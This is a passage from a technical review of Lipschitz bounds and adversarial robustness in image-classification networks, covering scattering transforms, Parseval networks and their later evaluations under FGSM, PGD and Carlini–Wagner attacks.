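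The true Lipschitz constant is at least 1.44, because a small enough perturbation in the right direction produces a gain arbitrarily close to that value. The paper argues that the constant is probably not much larger, since 50 photographs of a single class, the tench, gave a similar range of values and noise images gave lower ones. That seems optimistic, because the gain may be largest at an image that is neither a photograph nor noise, and nobody searched for such an image.

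In a million random pairs of photographs, the distance between AlexNet's outputs was at most 0.0073 times the distance between the images, about 1/200 of the local gain. The directions in which the output changes steeply differ from image to image, and the steepness fades quickly with distance from the image, so comparing two unrelated photographs rarely detects it.

The ReLUs seem to account for part of the gap between the bound and the measurements. Replacing every ReLU with the identity function raised the largest ratio about twelvefold for AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet. These figures only suggest how much the ReLUs shrink distances in the original networks, because the weights were trained with the ReLUs in place.

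The direction of greatest local gain also works as an attack. The researchers moved 50 images along it until AlexNet's prediction changed, in one case from king snake to loggerhead turtle. This took a perturbation of length around 1,000 on the 0–255 scale, or about 2.5 levels per colour value. At that distance the output changes much less per unit of input than close to the image, but this direction still did better than most of 1,000 random ones.

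### Adding up energy across filters

A bound can also be loose because it treats filters separately. Balan, Singh and Zou (2017), in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, instead added up the energy, meaning the squared length, that a whole group of filters sends on. If filters with responses H₁, H₂, … all receive the same perturbation δ, Parseval's formula says that their outputs together have at most B times the energy of δ, where

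B = the largest value of |H₁[k]|² + |H₂[k]|² + … at any frequency k.

Bounding each filter by its own peak and then adding the peaks can give a much larger number. For example, the filters [1, 1]/2 and [1, −1]/2 average and subtract neighbouring samples. Their squared gains at frequency ω are cos²(ω/2) and sin²(ω/2). Each peaks at 1, so adding the peaks gives 2, but the sum is exactly 1 at every frequency. The pair splits the energy of every signal between its two outputs without creating or losing any. This makes it a Parseval tight frame, a set of vectors that preserves the length of every signal analysed with it. (A frame in general has both an upper and a lower limit on this energy, and only the upper one matters for stability.)

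Balan and colleagues proved that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the product of its layers' values of B, counting any value below 1 as 1 after the first layer. They tested this bound on a scattering network built from Haar wavelets, which compare the average of one stretch of a signal with the average of the next. With three wavelets per node and three layers, the network has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 outputs. Each path from input to output has a gain of at most 1, so bounding the paths separately shows that the squared distance between two inputs can grow at most 40-fold. Adding up the energy at each frequency instead lowers this factor to 1. This bound is exact because the first output is a plain average, which passes a constant signal at full strength.

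*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* refines the method for networks in which every layer both produces features for a classifier and passes signals to the next layer. Because the same energy cannot go to both, the paper sets separate limits on the energy in the features, the energy passed on, and the total. It then uses linear programming, which finds the largest value of a sum under such limits, to find the worst possible split.

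In the paper's small test network, the first two layers can each send out 1.433 units of energy per unit received, but at most 1 unit can continue. The third layer can send out 2 units per unit received, and the fourth turns whatever reaches it into features. Multiplying the totals gives 1.433 × 1.433 × 2, or about 4.11 (the paper prints 4.102). That assumes all 1.433 units continue from each of the first two layers, which the limits forbid. In the true worst case, 1 unit continues and 0.433 units leave as features, twice over, and the remaining unit becomes 2, so the total is

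0.433 + 0.433 + 2 = 2.866.

A simpler rule that ignores the limit on the total gives 5. These numbers are all for squared distances. For unsquared distances, the linear program lowers the bound from about 2.03 to 1.69.

For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the linear program gives no improvement over the product of the layer bounds, because both networks produce their features only at the end and there is no energy to split at earlier layers.

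### Wavelets, modulus and averaging

Stéphane Mallat introduced the scattering transform, and he and Joan Bruna, who also co-authored the AlexNet bounds, applied it to images. The transform repeats three operations. It filters the signal with a set of wavelets, each of which responds to one band of frequencies. It then takes the modulus, or absolute value, of every output and smooths the results into features with an averaging filter. The unaveraged signals also go through another round of wavelets, which recovers some of the detail that averaging removes.

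The alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1 illustrates the three operations. Averaging it directly gives 0, the same as for a blank signal. The difference filter [1, −1]/2 returns an alternating signal of the same strength, the modulus turns that into 1, 1, 1, 1, and averaging gives 1. Shifting the original signal by one sample flips all its signs, but the result is still 1.

Let A[k] be the frequency response of the averaging filter and W₁[k], W₂[k], … those of the wavelets. The Littlewood–Paley condition requires that

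|A[k]|² + |W₁[k]|² + |W₂[k]|² + … ≤ 1 at every frequency k.

This is the earlier energy bound with B = 1. The proof that the transform never expands distances takes three steps:

1. Compare the inputs x and x + δ. Filtering is linear, so the outputs of each filter differ by the filtered δ. By the Littlewood–Paley condition and Parseval's formula, the squared lengths of these differences add up to at most ‖δ‖².
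2. The modulus cannot increase a difference, because | |p| − |q| | ≤ |p − q| for any numbers p and q. Let E₀ be the squared distance between the first features of x and x + δ, and R₁ the total squared distance between the signals that continue. Then E₀ + R₁ ≤ ‖δ‖².
3. The next layer applies the same operations to the signals that continued, so E₁ + R₂ ≤ R₁, and so on down to the last layer, which only averages. Substituting each inequality into the one before gives

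E₀ + E₁ + E₂ + … ≤ ‖δ‖².

The left side is the squared distance between the complete sets of features, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any number of layers. The proof uses only the condition on the wavelets' squared responses, so it also holds for other filters that meet this condition, including the Parseval filter banks that later researchers learned from data.

The second step would fail if the network squared its signals instead of taking the modulus, because the slope of the squaring function grows with its input. Balan and colleagues could bound the squared version only by limiting both the input values and the filter weights.

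A network can satisfy the condition for a constant of 1 and still be useless, for example if all its filters are zero. When the squared responses add up to exactly 1, as in the Haar pair, each filtering step preserves all the energy, so the transform discards information only through the modulus and the averaging. Balan and colleagues argue that a classifier should lose some information, because it has to ignore differences between images of the same class.

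### Translation

Every operation in the cascade treats all positions alike, so if the input shifts by c samples, so do the features. The final averaging reduces the effect of this shift. Suppose it is a moving average over T samples. Moving the window by one sample adds one value and drops another, each weighted by 1/T, so the change in a feature signal has norm at most 2/T times the norm of the signal before averaging. For a shift of c samples, the factor is at most 2c/T. For a one-sample shift, this bound is 1/4 with a window of 8 samples and 1/32 with a window of 64.

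The transform is therefore exactly invariant to translation only in the limit of an infinitely wide window, as *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* notes, or when the window covers the whole signal and the padding is circular. Practical versions use a finite window, so they are only approximately invariant. Wider averaging also discards more information about position, and exact shift invariance can make a network less robust to adversarial perturbations.

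### Small deformations

A deformation moves each point of an image by its own small amount, replacing x(t) with x(t − τ(t)), where τ(t) is the displacement at position t. Handwriting varies this way, as do photographs of the same object from slightly different angles.

High frequencies are much more sensitive to deformation than low ones. Squeezing the pattern on a row of 224 pixels by 1% moves no point by more than about 2 pixels. A wave with 2 cycles across the row then has 2.02, and the difference between the old and new waves has a norm about 7% of the original's. A wave with 100 cycles then has 101. Waves with different whole numbers of cycles are orthogonal over the row, so the norm of this difference is √2 times the original's. A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees only that the features change by no more than this large distance. A representation made of the magnitudes |X[k]| of the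 waves would change completely, even though those magnitudes are invariant to circular shifts.

Wavelets avoid this because their bands get wider as the frequency rises. One wavelet might cover 32 to 64 cycles and the next 64 to 128, so waves with 100 and 101 cycles pass through the same filter with nearly the same gain. The modulus then removes the rapid oscillation. When a complex wavelet filters a single wave, the output is a complex number that rotates as the position changes, but its absolute value is constant. The waves with 100 and 101 cycles therefore both become signals with 0 cycles.

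If the wavelet receives two equally strong waves, with 100 and 104 cycles, the modulus produces their beat, a pattern that rises and falls 4 times across the row. About 81% of the beat's energy is in its constant part and 18% is in a wave with 4 cycles. Squeezing the row by 1% only changes the 4 cycles to 4.04. Averaging keeps the constant part, and the next layer's wavelets capture the beat. The modulus discards the phase of the original wave.

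Balan and colleagues quote a deformation theorem for general filters. It applies to a signal x with no frequency above R and to a deformation whose displacement changes slowly from place to place (for images, by at most a quarter of a pixel per pixel). If the network's constant is 1 and the largest displacement is ‖τ‖∞, then the distance between the features of x and those of its deformed version is at most

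C · R · ‖τ‖∞ · ‖x‖,

where C is a fixed number. The bound gets worse as R grows, as the example of the two waves would suggest. In fact, the theorem follows from a limit on how far the deformation moves the signal itself, combined with the fact that the network does not expand that distance. The same argument works for the identity function, so the theorem is no evidence that the features are more stable under deformation than the raw pixels.

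Mallat's theorem uses the wavelets. His bound divides the displacement by the width of the averaging window, so a uniform shift has little effect when the window is wide. The rest of the bound depends on how strongly the deformation τ stretches the signal locally, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term for the curvature of τ, and has no factor for the signal's highest frequency. The wavelets must satisfy an extra admissibility condition, which Balan and colleagues consider restrictive.

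### From stable features to a stable prediction

The filters of a scattering transform are fixed rather than learned from data, which makes the bound easy to prove but prevents the filters from adapting to the task. Scattering features work well on handwritten digits and textures, but networks with learned filters are more accurate on harder image datasets such as ImageNet. The number of outputs is also a practical problem, because with three wavelets per node it triples at every layer, so users have to select a few branches.

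The bound also covers only the features, not the classifier that uses them to make a prediction. If that classifier is linear with spectral norm s, the Lipschitz constant of the whole system can be as large as s, and the certified radius for a given margin is inversely proportional to s.

AlexNet's three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Adding layers with the same bounds on top of scattering features would raise the overall bound from 1 to about 50.

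The size of s depends partly on how far apart the features of different classes are. If two images from different classes have features only 0.01 apart, a classifier needs a gain of at least 100 to separate their scores by 1. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* therefore proposed a ratio that increases with both separation and stability. It is the squared distance between the average features of two classes, divided by the sum of the classes' Lipschitz bounds. In an experiment with randomly generated convolutional networks and a linear classifier that distinguished the digits 3 and 8, the error rate tended to fall as this ratio rose. The experiment used only clean images, so it did not test robustness, and the paper left open how to train a network to increase the ratio.

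Ordinary training does nothing to keep s small, because larger weights keep lowering the loss even after the classifier gets every training image right.

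## Parseval networks, 2017

Cisse and colleagues at Facebook AI Research developed Parseval networks to combine learned filters with a small Lipschitz bound. The scattering transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but its filters are fixed, while ordinary networks with learned filters usually have a product bound too large to be useful. In a Parseval network, a small correction after each ordinary training step pulls the weights of each hidden layer towards a matrix with spectral norm 1. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that penalising spectral norms might help, but they published no algorithm or experiment.

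### A bound on the loss under attack

The case for a small Lipschitz constant starts here from the training loss, not from the margin. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores, and λ the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of those scores. If a perturbation has size at most ε, the scores move by at most Λε, so the loss rises by at most λΛε. This is true for every image, so it is also true on average:

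adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λΛε.

The adversarial loss is the average loss when every image receives its worst perturbation of size ε. For the softmax loss, λ is at most √2. (The slope of this loss is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If the correct class has probability p, its entry is −(1 − p) and the others add up to 1 − p, so the length of the list is at most √2 · (1 − p).)

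A bound on the loss also limits the number of errors. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify is therefore at most the adversarial loss divided by 0.69. With Λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a clean loss of 0.1, that limit is (0.1 + 0.14)/0.69, or about 35%.

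Cisse and colleagues cite a theorem as a second reason to keep Λ small. It bounds the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data, and the bound depends on both Λ and the number of small balls needed to cover the input space. That number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the theorem gives no useful numerical bound for images.

### Orthonormal rows

Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected layer, with one row for each output. The spectral norm of W depends on the angles between its rows as well as their lengths, so limiting the lengths alone does not keep the norm at or below 1. For example, a hundred identical rows of length 1 produce the same output a hundred times, which gives W a spectral norm of 10. If the rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, then WWᵀ = I and every singular value is exactly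 1.

The columns of such a matrix form a Parseval tight frame, which gave the networks their name. The transpose Wᵀ preserves the length of every signal, but W itself may erase part of its input. For example, W = [0.6, 0.8] has one row of length 1. It maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to 1 and the input (0.8, −0.6), which has the same length, to 0. The bound requires only that the gain of W never exceed 1, which is still true here.

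### The kernel matrix and the convolution

For a convolutional layer, Cisse and colleagues write the weights of each filter as one row of a kernel matrix W. The layer copies every window of the input into a column and multiplies each column by W. With filters of width 2k + 1, an input sample appears in up to 2k + 1 windows, so the copying can multiply the squared length of a perturbation by up to 2k + 1. The gain of the convolution is therefore at most √(2k + 1) times the spectral norm of W, and a Parseval network divides the layer's output by √(2k + 1) to compensate. For 3 × 3 filters on an image, each pixel appears in up to nine windows, so the divisor is 3.

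This guarantees a worst-case gain of at most 1, but it does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, the filters [0, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1]/√3 both satisfy the constraint exactly, because each has a kernel matrix with a single row of norm 1.

| Filter | Overlap with its copy shifted by one sample | Peak gain | Peak gain after division by √3 | Lowest gain after division by √3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
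| [0, 1, 0] | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| [1, 1, 1]/√3 | 2/3 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 |

The filter [0, 1, 0] copies its input, so after the division it scales every frequency by 0.58. The filter [1, 1, 1]/√3 becomes a moving average, which passes a constant signal at full strength and removes a wave that repeats every three samples.

The difference comes from the overlap in the second column, which is the inner product of each filter with its own shifted copy. Written as one large matrix, a convolution has a row for every position of every filter. It is orthogonal only if all these rows are perpendicular, including shifted copies of the same filter. The kernel matrix contains each filter only once, so making its rows orthonormal does not limit the overlap between shifted copies. Later exact constructions also make the shifted copies perpendicular.

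Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, in general, the spectral norm of a convolution is at least that of its kernel matrix and at most √n times as large, where n is the largest number of windows that share an input value. The two filters above are at the two ends of this range. Tsuzuku and colleagues also counted n more carefully. A 3 × 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time has at most four windows over any pixel, so dividing by 2 would be enough, and dividing by 3 shrinks the signal more than the guarantee requires.

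This unneeded shrinking compounds across layers. If ten 3 × 3 layers each copied their input, the divisions would together shrink the signal by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The perturbation would shrink by the same factor, so the network would be no less stable. But the margin would also shrink while the product bound stayed at 1, so a certified radius computed from that bound would be about 59,000 times too small.

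### Convex combinations in place of sums

A residual network adds the input of each block to its output, x + f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks in a row give a bound of 4,096. Parseval networks use a weighted average instead:

αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two branches, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, has a constant of at most α + (1 − α) = 1. The network learns the weights of each average. After a gradient step, the two weights may no longer add up to 1, so the algorithm replaces them with the nearest pair of nonnegative weights that do. It subtracts the same number from both and sets any negative result to zero. For example, (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4), while (1.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0), which removes the second branch from the average.

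For the final layer, Cisse and colleagues use only weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, instead of this constraint, and they rely on it to control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

### The training algorithm

One step of Parseval training goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W and the averaging weights α.
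2. Take an ordinary gradient step on both.
3. In each hidden layer, select some or all rows of W and replace that part of the matrix, W, by (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, where β is a small positive number.
4. Replace each set of averaging weights with the nearest valid one.

Exact methods exist for keeping a matrix orthonormal during training, but Cisse and colleagues considered them too slow for neural networks. Their third step is instead a single step of gradient descent on a penalty proportional to ‖WWᵀ − I‖². (The paper prints WᵀW, which cannot equal I when W has more columns than rows. The slip does no harm, because the two penalties differ only by a constant and lead to the same update.)

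The update changes the singular values of W but not the directions that belong to them. Write W = USVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and S the singular values. Then WWᵀW = US³Vᵀ, so each singular value s changes separately:

s ← s(1 + β(1 − s²)).

A value between 0 and 1 grows, a value slightly above 1 shrinks, and a value of exactly 1 stays where it is. To see how fast this happens, write s = 1 + e with a small deviation e. Then 1 − s² is about −2e, and the update becomes

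e ← (1 − 2β)e.

For the CIFAR datasets, β was 0.0003, so the deviation shrinks by a factor of 2.72 in 1/(2β) steps, or about 1,700. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, that is a little over four passes through the data. For SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs, β was 0.0001, so the same reduction takes 5,000 steps.

The ordinary gradient steps push the singular values away from 1. If they raised a singular value s by 0.0001 at every step, it would settle at s = 1.14, where the correction with β = 0.0003 cancels the increase. The constraint is therefore approximate. It should hold more closely towards the end of training on CIFAR, because the learning rate, which sets the size of the gradient steps, falls by a factor of 125 while β stays the same.

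Cisse and colleagues checked the result by plotting the singular values of two layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The values cluster tightly around 1 after Parseval training but are widely spread after ordinary training, and with weight decay many are close to zero. The researchers report similar plots for convolutional networks, but those show the singular values of the kernel matrices, which differ from those of the convolutions. Small deviations from 1 also multiply across layers, so if each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.02, the product bound would be 1.74.

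Large fully connected layers need a faster method because the computation for the correction grows with the square of the number of rows. In layers with 2,048 outputs, updating a random 30% of the rows reduced the computation to about 9% of that for a full update. But the rows also become perpendicular more slowly, because any given pair is selected together only about 9% of the time. Convolutional kernels are small enough to update in full with negligible computation.

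### Accuracy under FGSM

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have fewer layers than standard residual networks and more channels in each. The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) had 28 layers, and those for SVHN had 16. The ordinary networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Cisse and colleagues also trained CIFAR networks on batches with half the examples replaced by FGSM examples.

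Cisse et al. attacked every network with FGSM and measured attack strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖). A lower ratio means a stronger attack. Accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
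| CIFAR-10, ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary, adversarial training | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval, adversarial training | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
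| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks were more accurate under every attack in the table. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, from 44.62% to 55.41%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly on both CIFAR datasets, which is unusual for a defence. Cisse and colleagues state that clean accuracy improved on all the datasets, but in their table it fell slightly on SVHN, from 98.38% to 98.13%.

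At 33 dB on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary network's accuracy by almost 18 points, while the Parseval constraints raised it by less than 2. Combining the two did not always help. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, the Parseval network with adversarial training scored 39.56%, below both the ordinary network with adversarial training (51.78%) and the Parseval network without it (41.19%). This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the combination works well against strong perturbations. The low score may come from one bad training run, which can't be ruled out because the table gives no spread over repeated runs.

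A third version kept the orthonormal rows but used ordinary residual sums. Without adversarial training, it was less accurate than the ordinary network on both CIFAR datasets at 33 dB, the strongest attack (61.38% against 67.21%, and 32.99% against 34.49%). On these datasets, the gain over the ordinary network at 33 dB came only when the network also used weighted averages. On SVHN, orthonormal rows alone did slightly better at 33 dB than the full method.

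Results were similar for fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, Parseval networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and on MNIST, networks trained with both methods were the most robust. The convolutional Parseval networks also learned faster. Cisse and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' weight matrices stay well conditioned, meaning that they scale inputs by similar amounts in every direction.

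### How strong the attacks were

At a ratio of 33 dB, ‖δ‖ is 2.2% of ‖x‖. At 40 dB it is 1%, and at 50 dB about 0.3%. To compare these ratios with the usual ℓ∞ limits, one has to assume a norm for the image. If the values of a CIFAR-10 image run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of 0.54, its norm is about 30. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, so at 33 dB that amount is about 3/255. At 45 and 50 dB it is less than 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

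The later standard, which Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, is 8/255. For the same image that is 5.8% of the norm, or about 25 dB, so the strongest attack in the table, at 33 dB, was less than half as large. It may have been weaker still, because Cisse and colleagues normalised their CIFAR images to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and do not state whether they measured the ratio before or after this step. If they measured it afterwards, 33 dB corresponds to about 1.4/255. They note that a person can see the perturbation at 30 dB.

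The constraint also does not match the attack, because orthonormal rows limit a layer's gain in ℓ2, while FGSM perturbations are limited in ℓ∞. A layer's ℓ∞ gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A 3 × 3 filter over 160 channels has 1,440 weights, and if they all have equal magnitude and the row has length 1, that sum is √1440, or about 38. Even after division by 3, the layer could enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation almost 13 times. Cisse and colleagues describe rescaling the rows to limit the ℓ∞ gain as well, but they did not test this.

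The more serious weakness is that FGSM, though a common test in early 2017, takes only one step and is weaker than PGD.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same 16-layer architecture on SVHN with the same β and tested it with 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to look for the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 norm that changes the prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations up to the stated ℓ2 size, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

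| Perturbation size | Ordinary (weight decay) | Parseval | Penalty on spectral norms | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

Here the Parseval network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every size. If a typical SVHN image has a norm of about 27, a perturbation of length 0.5 is 1.9% of that norm, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 dB. At that size, this Parseval network had an accuracy of 17.92%, whereas Cisse and colleagues reported 88.47% for theirs under FGSM at 33 dB, a slightly larger perturbation. Different people trained the two networks, and FGSM uses ℓ2 size inefficiently because it spreads its change over all the pixels. Even so, a difference of about 70 points suggests that the 2017 figures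 greatly overstate how robust either kind of network was.

Two other tests gave more favorable results for the method. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) wrote their own version of Parseval training for an 18-layer residual network and trained ten copies of each model on CIFAR-10. They fixed the averaging weights at 0.5 and set β to 0.01, about 33 times the original value, so a small deviation shrinks by a factor of 2.72 in 50 steps. They confirmed the gain in clean accuracy. Against Gaussian noise and FGSM, the most robust network combined Parseval training with their own penalty, which limits how quickly the distances between classes change from layer to layer. They drew similar conclusions from DeepFool, a many-step attack that estimates the shortest successful perturbation.

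The rescaling in *Parseval Networks* may be too weak for a guarantee. The paper divides by √(2k + 1), where k is defined as the kernel size. Read literally, this makes the divisor about 2.65 for a 3 × 3 kernel, but the bound requires 3.

Lassance and colleagues also switched off random units in the trained networks. With 40% of the units off, the Parseval networks did worse on average than the ordinary ones, so stability to input perturbations evidently does not carry over to damage inside the network.

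*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) reports these experiments again and adds a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, which it equates with about 33 dB. This size is close to the 3/255 calculated above. The paper also tests the networks on FGSM images computed from a different network, to guard against gradient masking, in which a network's own gradients mislead the attacker even though small adversarial perturbations exist. It concludes that Parseval training and the Laplacian penalty both provide real robustness, and that the Laplacian penalty provides more.

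The evidence for an advantage over ordinary training is therefore mixed, and none of it comes from a many-step attack at 8/255. Surveys still repeat the original claims. For example, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Parseval networks as more robust than ordinary ones, with Lipschitz constants below 1 in their linear, convolutional and aggregation layers.

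### Batch normalisation and the missing certificates

Cisse and colleagues reported no certified radii, although a network with a known Lipschitz constant can provide them with almost no extra computation. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent, since a network may be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier with small margins has exact but tiny certified radii. An actual certificate for a Parseval network would need both a valid bound for every layer and large margins.

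The bound does not hold with batch normalisation. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the Parseval analysis leaves out these layers, although the experiments used them. A batch-normalisation layer divides each channel by its standard deviation and then multiplies it by a learned number. If the layer follows a convolution, dividing the convolution's output by 3 also divides the standard deviation by 3, so the normalised output stays the same. The orthonormal rows still affect the relative gains of different directions, but they no longer control the overall scale.

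In the SVHN experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network with their own method, which includes the normalisation layers in the bound and enlarges the margins, and certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. They could not give comparable guarantees for the Parseval network or the other two networks. Later networks designed for certification combine bounded layers with losses that reward large margins.

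They also object that the loss is the wrong quantity to control. Rescaling the scores changes Λ but no prediction, so a small Λ alone can't rule out adversarial perturbations. They are right, but the original bound can still be informative because rescaling also changes the clean loss. Dividing an accurate network's scores by 100, for example, brings its predicted probabilities close together and raises its clean loss. With ten classes, the loss approaches ln 10, or about 2.3, far above the 0.69 at which the bound stops limiting errors. The bound is informative only if the clean loss and Λ are both small, and Cisse and colleagues did not report the two together.

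Tsuzuku and colleagues also object that Parseval training raises the small singular values to 1, although a spectral norm of 1 requires only that no singular value exceed 1. A layer then cannot weaken features that are useless for the task, and an attacker may exploit those features. However, a layer with fewer outputs than inputs still erases some directions, and ReLUs also remove information.

Cisse and colleagues also counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 99% of the variation in each layer's output in their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. In the fourth hidden layer, it was 56% of all dimensions for the Parseval network, 0.5% for the ordinary network and 0.4% for the adversarially trained one. They interpreted this as better use of the Parseval network's capacity. Images of a single class needed only 19% of that network's dimensions on average, which in their view makes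 the classes easier to separate. But the figures also fit the objection that the Parseval network keeps unnecessary variation. The adversarially trained network was about as robust in their FGSM test with less than a hundredth of the dimensions, so robustness doesn't require keeping so many.

### An explanation from sparse signals

The Lipschitz bound gives no reason to raise small singular values, but a theory by Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, does. They assume that every image is a weighted sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a fixed collection called a dictionary. An image is then x = DΓ, where the columns of D are the atoms and Γ is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. In a convolutional dictionary, the atoms are small filters placed at every possible position. The abstract of an earlier version, *Classification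 Stability for Sparse-Modeled Signals*, presents the theory as a new interpretation of the robustness of Parseval networks.

A classifier for such images first estimates Γ from the perturbed image x + δ and then applies a linear rule to the estimate. A simple way to estimate Γ is to take the inner product of the image with every atom, subtract a threshold and replace negative results with zero. A convolutional layer with an offset and a ReLU performs these same operations, so a convolutional network can be read as a chain of such estimates.

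Its stability depends on how similar the atoms are. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. Suppose an image consists of a single atom with coefficient 1. The inner product with the correct atom is 1, and with the most similar wrong atom it can be μ. A perturbation of length ε changes each inner product by at most ε. To separate the two atoms in every case, the threshold has to lie above μ + ε and below 1 − ε, which is possible only if

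ε < (1 − μ)/2.

With μ = 0 the layer tolerates perturbations up to 0.5, but with μ = 0.9 only up to 0.05.

Romano and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised method that finds the sparsest Γ consistent with the perturbed image. The true coefficients and the estimate both reproduce that image to within ε, so the two images they describe are at most 2ε apart. If D preserves the distances between sparse lists of coefficients reasonably well, the two lists must be close as well, and a linear classifier with weights w gives them similar scores. Let m be the smallest distance of any correct score from zero in a two-class problem, and k a number larger than the count of active atoms in any neighbourhood. For low enough coherence, the prediction is safe if

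ε < m · √(1 − (2k − 1)μ) / (2‖w‖).

With m = ‖w‖ = 1 and k = 5, the limit is 0.37 for μ = 0.05 and 0.16 for μ = 0.1. The theorem gives no guarantee when μ ≥ 1/9.

If the filters are the atoms, the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the inner products between different filters. The Parseval penalty pushes these entries towards zero, which lowers the average coherence. However, the theorem depends on the largest coherence, which a single pair of similar filters can keep high.

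Shifted copies of each filter are a bigger problem for this explanation. A convolutional dictionary contains each filter at every position, so its coherence also depends on the overlap between these copies. The filter [1, 1, 1]/√3 meets the Parseval constraint, but its inner product with a copy shifted by one sample is 2/3. At that coherence, the theorem covers at most one active atom per neighbourhood. The difference between an orthonormal kernel matrix and an orthogonal convolution therefore weakens the sparse explanation as much as it weakens the Lipschitz bound.

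The theory also assumes that the dictionary is known and that images follow the model. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds in their tests on real images. They compared an ordinary forward pass with basis pursuit, which refines its estimate of Γ over several rounds, and found basis pursuit more robust to FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They did not test a Parseval network. The guarantee for basis pursuit weakens quickly with depth, because the allowed error grows by a factor of at least 7.5 per layer, or more than 400 over three layers.

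The two accounts disagree about whether raising the small singular values helps. In the sparse model it does, because D must not bring different lists of coefficients close together, but according to Tsuzuku and colleagues it is harmful. Their SVHN table allows a rough test because it includes a network trained with a spectral norm penalty, which acts only on the largest singular value of each layer. That network was more accurate than the Parseval network at every perturbation size, by 2.3 points at 0.2, 2.4 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 1.0. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but they do not support the idea that raising the small singular values makes a network more robust.

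## Exactly orthogonal convolutions

Parseval training does not make a convolution exactly orthogonal, for two reasons. The correction after each gradient step only moves singular values towards 1, and it acts on the kernel matrix, which ignores the overlap between shifted copies of a filter. Later researchers fixed both problems by having the optimiser adjust unconstrained parameters. A formula converts any values of these parameters into a convolution whose own singular values all equal 1, up to rounding error.

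Orthogonal layers also tighten the product bound. An orthogonal layer has a gain of 1 in every direction, so a chain of such layers without ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product bound. According to Brau and colleagues, chaining layers with a constant of 1 is by far the most common way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant.

### One small matrix for each frequency

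With circular padding, the Fourier transform splits a many-channel convolution into small matrices, one for each frequency. Szegedy and colleagues had used the largest singular value of these matrices to bound AlexNet's layers. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved that the matrices together contain every singular value of the layer. Take m input channels, m output channels, n × n images and filters that move one pixel at a time. The argument has four steps:

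1. Apply the Fourier transform to every input and output channel. With suitable scaling the transform preserves lengths, so the layer's singular values stay the same.
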